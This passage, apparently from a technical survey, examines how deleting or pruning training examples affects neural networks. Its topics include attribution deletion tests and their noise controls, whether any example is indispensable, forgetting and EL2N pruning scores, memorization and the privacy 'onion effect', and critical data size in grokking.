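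For each dataset, they trained networks with five seeds and picked 100 test examples that all five classified correctly. For each of these queries, they deleted the top-ranked training examples in groups of six increasing sizes, retrained with three seeds per group and recorded whether the networks misclassified the query on average. That comes to

100 queries × 6 group sizes × 3 seeds = 1,800 training runs

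for each attribution method on each dataset. This is a maximum, because they stopped testing a query once it had flipped. They ran the same procedure with random training examples from the query's class.

SOURCE flipped more predictions than four other methods, including TRAK and influence functions, on pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and a task of judging whether one sentence implies another. Its lead was larger on handwritten digits when the network trained first on digits rotated by several angles and then on digits rotated by another angle. Bae and colleagues deleted only first-stage examples, and the queries came from the second stage. One would expect SOURCE to help here because influence functions cannot represent separate stages.

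The deletion test and the linear datamodeling score (LDS) can rank methods differently. On CIFAR-10, SOURCE did not have the highest LDS when each method averaged its scores over ten networks, but it flipped the most predictions. The LDS depends on the scores of all the training examples, whereas the deletion test depends only on which examples score highest.

### How these tests go wrong

A weak ranking of the training examples makes predictions seem more robust than they are. Ilyas and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 search with rankings based on influence functions, on similarity between the network's internal representations of the images, and on TracIn, which compares gradients at several points in training. Even the best of these took more than 600 deletions to flip 20% of the predictions, over 15 times the 40 needed with datamodels. These were not the strongest possible alternatives,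 since the influence functions covered only the network's last layer.

Retraining noise has the opposite effect, because it can flip a prediction even when the deletions do nothing. If networks classify a query correctly in 80% of runs, the query has a 33% chance of passing a five-seed check like the one in the SOURCE test. If it passes and the deletions have no effect, one new run per group gives a 20% chance of a false flip at each group size. The chance of at least one false flip across six sizes is 74%. With three runs per group, at least two of which must be wrong, it is still 48%. These figures assume new seeds for each group size. False flips are much less likely for queries that networks almost always classify correctly, and Ilyas and colleagues' 20 runs per group give more protection than three.

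Tailor and colleagues retrain once per group, using the original run's initial weights and order of examples to isolate the effect of the deletion. Kwok and colleagues found that two such runs can still diverge, which can flip predictions that the deletion itself wouldn't have changed. Tailor and colleagues repeat their experiments with five seeds, which shows how much the share of flipped predictions varies. Repeating the experiments doesn't remove the false flips, because they raise the share every time.

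The remedy is to delete equally large groups of random examples from the query's class and run the same test. The same noise affects these groups, so only the difference between the two shares is evidence for the ranking. The random examples have to come from the query's class because deleting many pictures of planes makes "plane" a rarer label. Tailor and colleagues delete up to 1,200 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in the query's class. If the network simply adjusted to the new class sizes, deleting 1,200 images would by itself lower the log-odds of that class by about ln(5,000/3,800) = 0.27, enough to flip a borderline prediction. Deleting random images from all classes would not control for this effect, because it would leave the proportions almost unchanged.

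Experiments on image generators need a random control too, because a generated picture has no correct class and researchers often measure only how much it changes. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) retrained a generator from scratch without the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training images ranked as most important for a generated picture. It then measured how much the loss on that picture rose and how much the new version differed from it. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) found that generators retrained after random deletions produced almost the same pictures as before, while targeted deletions visibly changed the composition, style or content, so such changes can be informative.

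Even a well-controlled flip doesn't show that the deleted examples taught the model the feature it used. Tailor and colleagues tested this by adding a small patch to 50 CIFAR-10 images from each class and changing their labels to another class, which taught networks to misclassify test images with the patch. For each misclassified test image, they checked how many of the 50 responsible training images were among the 50 that a method ranked highest. InfoLoss found all of them, and a simple comparison of internal representations found 98.5%. TRAK found fewer than 1%, although it had flipped almost as many ordinary CIFAR-10 predictions as their own methods.

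## Whether successful training always requires a particular small set of examples

Deleting a few dozen well-chosen images can change one prediction, but a network that gets one more test picture wrong has still trained successfully. Whether training as a whole depends on a few particular examples is a separate question, and the answer depends on what counts as success. Call a training set *successful* if networks trained on it reach some chosen test accuracy, averaged over seeds. The idea that success depends on a few important examples can then mean four different things:

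- A small subset of the training set is enough.
- Certain examples are in every successful training set, so nothing can replace them.
- Deleting some small group of examples makes training fail.
- Training needs a minimum number of examples, whichever they are.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 interchangeable photographs, plus two unusual ones, X and Y. Depending on what success requires, different claims are true:

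| What success requires | Smallest successful set | Examples in every successful set | Smallest deletion that ruins training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 100 of the 1,000 | 100 | none | 901 |
| Any 100 of the 1,000, and X | 101 | X | 1 |
| Any 100 of the 1,000, and either X or Y | 101 | none | 2 |

In every row, about a tenth of the data is enough for training to succeed, and fewer than 100 examples are never enough. But training requires a particular example only when X has no substitute. Finding a small subset that works therefore doesn't show that training requires that particular subset.

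### Two successful sets with nothing in common

Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on random halves of CIFAR-10, and these networks reach about 90% accuracy. This is enough to show that no CIFAR-10 image is indispensable for reaching that accuracy. An indispensable image would have to be in every successful training set, so no two successful sets could be completely different. The images left out of any half make up another half, and if more than half of all possible halves are successful, at least one half and its complement must both be successful.

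The same networks can be used to estimate the minimum size of a group of images whose deletion would ruin training. This requires assuming that adding examples never turns a successful set into an unsuccessful one. The assumption isn't strictly true, because adding mislabeled images can lower accuracy, but it is reasonable for a fairly clean dataset. If deleting a certain group of g images from the full set ruins training, then every half that contains none of the group must fail too. A random half contains none of the group with probability about 1/2^g. If 99.9% of random halves succeed, 1/2^g can be at most 0.001, so the group must have at least 10 members, and the true minimum is probably far larger.

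Two sets with no files in common can still contain nearly identical pictures. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) used image-matching software to remove 5,275 duplicates from CIFAR-10, and many of these will have had a copy in each half. The argument therefore shows that training can succeed without any single file, but not that it could succeed without a particular kind of picture.

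In *The Amazing Stability of Flow Matching*, Briq, Kamp and colleagues (2026) trained two image generators on non-overlapping random subsets of a collection of celebrity portraits and started both from the same random noise. The resulting faces were nearly identical. A face-recognition model gave the matched pairs an average similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.34 for unrelated pairs. However, the generators worked on images compressed by another network, which Briq and colleagues trained on the same collection. If that network learned from both subsets, as seems likely, the two training sets were not completely separate.

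Dolma 1.7 is large enough to provide 23 non-overlapping samples of the size that Magnusson and colleagues used to train their largest language models. If any two random samples of that size give equally good models, which seems very likely, then no document in Dolma is necessary for a model of that quality.

### When the answer changes

The CIFAR-10 networks reach 93% accuracy when trained on the full training set. If success requires that accuracy, networks trained on random halves fail, and the disjoint-subsets argument doesn't apply. A related argument uses larger subsets. One can split the training set into ten parts and train ten networks, each without a different part. If all ten succeed, no example is indispensable, because each example was missing from one network's training set.

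As the threshold approaches the accuracy reached with the full training set, the parts must shrink until each contains a single example and the test becomes a leave-one-out experiment. At a threshold equal to the full-data accuracy, an example is indispensable if deleting it lowers average accuracy by even 0.001 percentage points and no other deletion makes up for the loss. Some examples may well meet this standard, but that isn't what people usually mean when they say training depends on them.

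Training can require a particular example if success means recognising every class as well as reaching the same threshold for overall accuracy. If one class has only one training photograph, training cannot succeed without it. Removing that photograph would barely change overall accuracy, because if the class makes up one in 1,000 test pictures, getting all of them wrong lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

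Briq and colleagues' generators show the same thing for a much larger group of examples. When the training data contained only portraits that a classifier had labelled female, noise that would otherwise have produced a man's face produced a woman's, and the other faces changed little. The model hadn't collapsed, but the remaining portraits didn't make up for the missing ones.

When only a few examples illustrate a rule, failing to find two disjoint subsets that each teach it to the network doesn't prove that any example is indispensable. Suppose there are four such examples, and the network can learn the rule from any three of them but not from fewer. Two disjoint subsets can't both contain three of the four, so they can't both succeed. Yet no single example is indispensable, because the other three are enough. To find out whether any example is indispensable, the experimenter has to delete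 each of the four separately. Here, each of those deletions would be harmless, but deleting any two examples would stop the network from learning the rule.

### How much data networks can do without

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) looked for unnecessary examples by tracking how networks learned them. A *forgetting event* happens when a network classifies a training image correctly, then gets it wrong the next time the image comes up. About 31% of CIFAR-10 training images had no forgetting events in any of five runs. These were mostly easy pictures, such as a plane in a clear sky.

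Toneva and colleagues then deleted the least-forgotten images and retrained from scratch. They could delete 30% of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy, and 35% while losing less than 0.2 points. When they deleted random images instead, accuracy fell quickly. They could delete 80% of MNIST and 50% of a harder version of MNIST with the pixels rearranged.

Toneva and colleagues also deleted blocks of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images from different parts of the ranking. Deleting more-forgotten images generally reduced accuracy more, but the reduction was smaller again for the most-forgotten images. Some of those were probably outliers or had wrong labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled 20% of the images, the mislabeled ones were among the most forgotten.

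Birodkar, Mobahi and Bengio (2019), in *Semantic Redundancies in Image-Classification Datasets*, searched for images that could replace one another. Within each class, they grouped images that a trained network represented in similar ways, then kept only the image closest to the centre of each group. Deleting 10% of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet this way didn't reduce accuracy, whereas deleting 10% at random always did. Every network trained for the same number of updates whatever the size of its training set, so differences in training length can't explain the result.

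The method found nothing to delete in CIFAR-100. Images in the same group were about seven times as far apart there as in CIFAR-10, so they were worse substitutes for one another. That doesn't mean every CIFAR-100 image is necessary. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, deleted 25% of CIFAR-100 with little or no loss. (Their paper says in one place that accuracy fell by 1% and in another that it didn't fall.)

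They ranked images by how wrong networks were about them early in training. Their *EL2N score* is

score = average over networks of √(sum over classes of (predicted probability − target)²)

where the target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With three classes, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.2 and 0.1 has an error of √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.37. If it gives the correct class only 0.1 and the others 0.8 and 0.1, the error is 1.21. Paul and colleagues averaged the scores over ten networks, deleted the images with the lowest scores, and retrained with new seeds. With the top half of CIFAR-10, accuracy was slightly higher than with the full training set. A random half costs about three points, judging by the networks of Ilyas and colleagues.

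An earlier version of the paper reported surprising results for deleting images before any training, using scores from untrained networks. Kirsch later found that a software bug caused these results. In the corrected version, scores from untrained networks work badly, but scores computed after a few epochs of training are useful.

A network trained on only part of the data can do better without the highest-scoring images. Paul and colleagues trained networks on 40% of CIFAR-10, taking a continuous stretch of the ranking and moving it gradually from easy images to hard ones. Accuracy rose as the images got harder, but the best stretch left out about 500 of the highest-scoring images, or 1% of the training set, which a simple ranking would have kept first. Leaving them out helped less when the networks trained on more of the data, and more when some of the labels were wrong.

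### Comparing chosen subsets with random ones

Random deletion works better than the pruning results suggest. Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, retested the forgetting and EL2N rankings, averaging the scores over ten networks and retraining with three seeds at each training set size. Using the rankings, they could delete about 40% of their CIFAR-10 training set with a negligible loss of accuracy. But networks trained after deleting the same share at random were only about 2 points less accurate. On MNIST, where they could delete about 90%, the rankings had an even smaller advantage over random deletion.

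When Freese and Theunissen kept only a very small part of the data, random images gave better results than the images that either ranking placed highest. Even the images ranked least important worked better than those ranked most important. They suggest that easy images are redundant when there are many of them but necessary when there are few. Paul and colleagues also found that accuracy dropped sharply after extreme pruning, and similarly propose that a set of only hard images leaves out common kinds of picture.

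Keeping only the top-ranked examples doesn't necessarily give the smallest subset that trains a network successfully, because how much an example matters depends on which others are kept. A network that has 500 photographs of ordinary cars can probably do without most of them, but a training set with no ordinary cars would prepare it badly for a test set full of them. The usual experiment shows only that one way of choosing images keeps enough variety down to a certain subset size.

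The choice of examples matters much more when some labels are wrong. In one comparison, *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) trained networks on either a subset of CIFAR-10 chosen by a score or a random subset. The chosen subset gave 0.44 points lower accuracy on clean data, but 7.21 points higher accuracy with 25% label noise. The experiment used seven pairs of runs, and the two runs in each pair shared their initial weights and mislabeled images. On clean data, the differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.25 points and therefore a standard error of 0.09, so even the small loss is well established. A score can improve accuracy by avoiding bad examples without finding any that are essential.

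When many labels were wrong, pruning by the forgetting and EL2N scores removed the mislabeled images last, because those images are hard to learn, and accuracy collapsed. Freese and Theunissen got better results by reversing the rankings. The same scoring method can work well on one dataset and very badly on another, which is a reason to be cautious about calling its top-ranked examples "important".

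Larger deletions than the original 10% are also possible on ImageNet. *Coresets from Trajectories* (2025) reports that ResNet-18, a small network, came within 0.5% of its full-data accuracy when trained on a chosen 75% of the images. This doesn't contradict the result from Birodkar and colleagues, because the two studies trained different networks and Birodkar and colleagues used a slightly stricter standard of success.

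### Deleting the images that networks memorize

The images that a network memorizes are natural candidates for an essential set, because the network can't learn their labels from other images. Feldman and Zhang deleted the 32% of ImageNet training images with memorization scores of at least 0.3. This lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while deleting the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6.

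Memorized images therefore contribute more than average, probably because most random images are easy and add little. But the difference was 0.8 points after deleting about 400,000 images, and the networks still worked. The memorized images help with unusual test pictures, but they are not a small set on which all ImageNet training depends.

The deletion of influential CIFAR-100 images, described earlier, did much more damage for its size. Removing at most 2% of the training set lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Networks trained on a random 70% of the data reached 72.3%, so deleting the influential images lowered accuracy about two-thirds as much as deleting a random 30%.

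Nearly all of this loss, 2.4 of the 2.5 points, came from the 888 test images for which Feldman and Zhang had selected those training images. The same deletion would probably lower accuracy less on a new set of test images, since other training images would be useful for those. The result provides no evidence that the network's accuracy in general depends on a small group of training images.

### The onion effect

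Deleting the most memorized examples can cause a network to memorize others. Carlini and colleagues discovered this while studying *membership inference*, an attack for determining whether a particular example was in a network's training set. They train many networks with the example and many without it, and record the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores each network gives the example. They then check whether the gap for the network under attack looks more like those from the networks trained with the example or without it. The attack works best on examples whose inclusion in training strongly affects the network's output on them. A memorization score measures a similar effect, but uses whether the network classifies the example correctly instead of the gap between scores.

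One study trained 200,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 to measure how exposed each image was to an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training set. When set to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 images that were not in the training set, the attack correctly identified 1.5% of those that were. Leaving the 5,000 most exposed images out of the calculation, without retraining, reduced this to 0.1%. Deleting those images and retraining reduced it only to 0.6%, because many of the 45,000 remaining images had become easier to identify.

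Carlini and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- Noise in the measurements was tiny. The scores from two separate groups of 100,000 networks had a correlation of 0.9998, and 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images were the same.
- A smaller training set was not the cause, because deleting 5,000 random images left the success of the attack almost unchanged.
- Duplicates didn't explain it either, since the effect persisted after the researchers removed them.
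- The networks hadn't run out of room to memorize. When the researchers replaced the 5,000 deleted images with randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-100, the remaining CIFAR-10 images did not become less exposed.

The likely explanation is that unusual images can help a network classify one another. For example, if the training set contains two photographs of frogs on a red background, the network can learn from one how to classify the other. Deleting the stranger of the two makes the other the only picture of its kind, so the network has to memorize it.

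Some images' exposure to the attack seems to depend on a few neighbours. Carlini and colleagues picked the ten images, excluding duplicates, whose exposure rose most after they deleted all 5,000 images. The attack's average success rate on these ten had risen from 71% to 90%. Deleting only 25 selected images for each target raised it from 71% to 82%. For ten random targets, the same procedure raised it only from 67% to 71%, so most images don't depend this much on a few neighbours.

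A list of important examples therefore applies to one training set and may be wrong once some of those examples are deleted. This matters for privacy, because a person whose photograph is safe today may become exposed when other people withdraw theirs. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models, where deleting particular emails from the training data and retraining made it possible to extract other emails.

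Still, the lists stay useful for a while. Carlini and colleagues repeated the deletion in 50 rounds of 100 images, scoring all the remaining images again before each round. More than 80% of the 5,000 images they deleted this way were also in the earlier deletion, and the attack worked about equally well after either one.

Scoring the images again made more difference when easy images were deleted. Kishida and Nakayama (2019), in *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training*, called an image easy if networks had a low loss on it early in training. When they deleted many easy images using a single fixed list, accuracy eventually fell sharply. Deleting 10% at a time and updating the list worked better. If most of the dogs in a dataset are white, using a fixed list may remove nearly all the white dogs, but if the list is updated, white dogs stop counting as easy once few are left.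 Deleting 30% of ImageNet's images with the updated list gave about 1.1 points more accuracy than deleting them at random.

### Whether networks agree on the important examples

Different seeds produce similar rankings of how hard images are to learn. Toneva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.892 between the numbers of forgetting events in two CIFAR-10 runs. Between the totals for two groups of five runs, it was 0.976. The formula used earlier for averages of leave-one-out effects predicts exactly this:

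5 × 0.892 / (1 + 4 × 0.892) = 0.976

The match suggests that each image has a stable tendency to be forgotten, with independent noise in each run. In contrast, the leave-one-out effects that K and Søgaard measured hardly agreed between seeds. Measuring how hard an image is to learn is evidently much easier than measuring how deleting it affects another image.

Published measures of agreement aren't always comparable. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) gives a rank correlation of about 0.95 for its own score after 30 epochs, and relatively low correlations for EL2N. It compares each run with the average of five runs, which includes the run itself. If the correlation between two separate runs is r, this comparison gives

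√((1 + 4r) / 5)

which is 0.45 even when r = 0. Treating the rank correlation like an ordinary one, a value of 0.95 corresponds to r = 0.88, about the same as for forgetting events. The low agreement for EL2N is one reason to average that score over several networks, as Paul and colleagues did.

Rankings of examples also carry over between kinds of network. Toneva and colleagues used forgetting events from ResNet18 to choose which 30% of CIFAR-10 to delete before training a larger network, which still performed close to its best. Kishida and Nakayama found that different networks largely agreed on which ImageNet images were easiest and hardest early in training.

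However, the rankings depend on what one measures and when. Kishida and Nakayama compared the easiest tenth of CIFAR-10 images at the beginning and end of training. The two sets shared only 13% to 24% of their images, depending on the network, compared with the 10% expected by chance. On CIFAR-100, Paul and colleagues found no correlation between memorization scores and either forgetting events or EL2N scores. Networks can therefore agree closely on each ranking even if no single list of important examples exists.

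Even when the same examples are hardest for many networks, those examples aren't necessarily required for successful training. A mislabeled photograph might be the hardest example in the dataset for all of ten networks, and all ten might perform better if trained without it.

### The first few hundred updates

Training might need particular examples at one stage even if it can do without them later. Paul, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, tested this for the very beginning of training. They studied a procedure that produces *sparse* networks, in which most of the weights are zero. It has four steps:

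1. Train the complete network for a few hundred updates and save its weights.
2. Continue training to the end, then permanently set the smallest 20% of the remaining weights to zero.
3. Return the other weights to their saved values and train again. Repeat the removal until the network is as sparse as desired.
4. Train the final sparse network from the saved values.

If the experimenter saves the weights before any training, the sparse network ends up less accurate. On CIFAR-10, training for about 400 updates before saving the weights was enough to prevent this. The researchers restricted the data during those updates and used the full training set for the rest of the procedure.

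Initial training on a small random subset worked as well as the same number of updates on the full dataset. For CIFAR-100, 4.1% of the images were enough. Using a suitable number of the easiest images, as ranked by EL2N, reduced the initial updates needed on CIFAR-10 from 400 to 200. Initial training on the hardest images was little better than none, although these images are among the most useful over a complete training run.

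The results were different for learning-rate warmup, which helps keep training stable at the high learning rates used later. Using only easy images during warmup gave the worst final accuracy, especially when warmup was long. Random images and hard images both worked if there were enough of them. Paul and colleagues suggest that the results differ because warmup takes up a much larger part of training than the few hundred updates needed for sparse networks.

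So easy images can be the best choice for one purpose and the worst for another, even within the early part of training. But random subsets were good enough for both, so neither result suggests that the network has to see particular images first. Clean labels seem to matter, though. When half of the labels in the initial phase were random, training on randomly chosen images was no better for finding sparse networks than skipping the phase. The easiest images still worked because few of them had wrong labels.

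### A minimum number of examples

A task can require a minimum amount of data without requiring any particular example. Clear cases come from *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training set and only much later begins to answer new questions correctly. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They drew the training examples at random from the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

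With 1,000 or 1,500 examples, the network memorized all of them but answered fewer than half of the test questions correctly. With about 2,000 examples, it memorized the training set within 500 updates and reached 100% on the test questions after about 3,500. With much larger training sets, it learned to answer new questions almost as soon as it had memorized the training examples.

The disjoint-subsets argument applies here too. The 12,769 questions contain six non-overlapping sets of 2,000. If training on a random set of that size usually succeeds, it will succeed on at least two of the six. Those two sets share no questions, so no individual question is necessary, although the network still needs enough of them.

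Zhu and colleagues define the critical size by average accuracy over random samples, so a smaller, carefully chosen set might also work. It would almost certainly need at least 113 examples, one for each possible answer, because a network is very unlikely to give an answer that never appeared in its training data. The smallest successful set for this network and training procedure therefore probably has between 113 and 2,000 examples. Finding it would mean searching through chosen subsets, which is much harder than drawing random ones.

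The threshold was less sharp for real text. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, test accuracy rose gradually from about 67% with small samples to about 80% with larger ones. On Yelp reviews, cutting the data to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about 5%. For tasks like these, the minimum number of examples depends heavily on the accuracy required, and accepting a few points less could reduce that number several times over.

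The minimum number of examples also depends on the training procedure. To produce grokking on the reviews, Zhu and colleagues made the initial weights ten times larger than usual and used weak weight decay, which slowed the move from memorizing to generalizing. Under these conditions, larger networks needed more reviews to reach the same accuracy. In ordinary training, larger language models usually learn more from the same amount of text, so the unusual starting weights may have caused this result.
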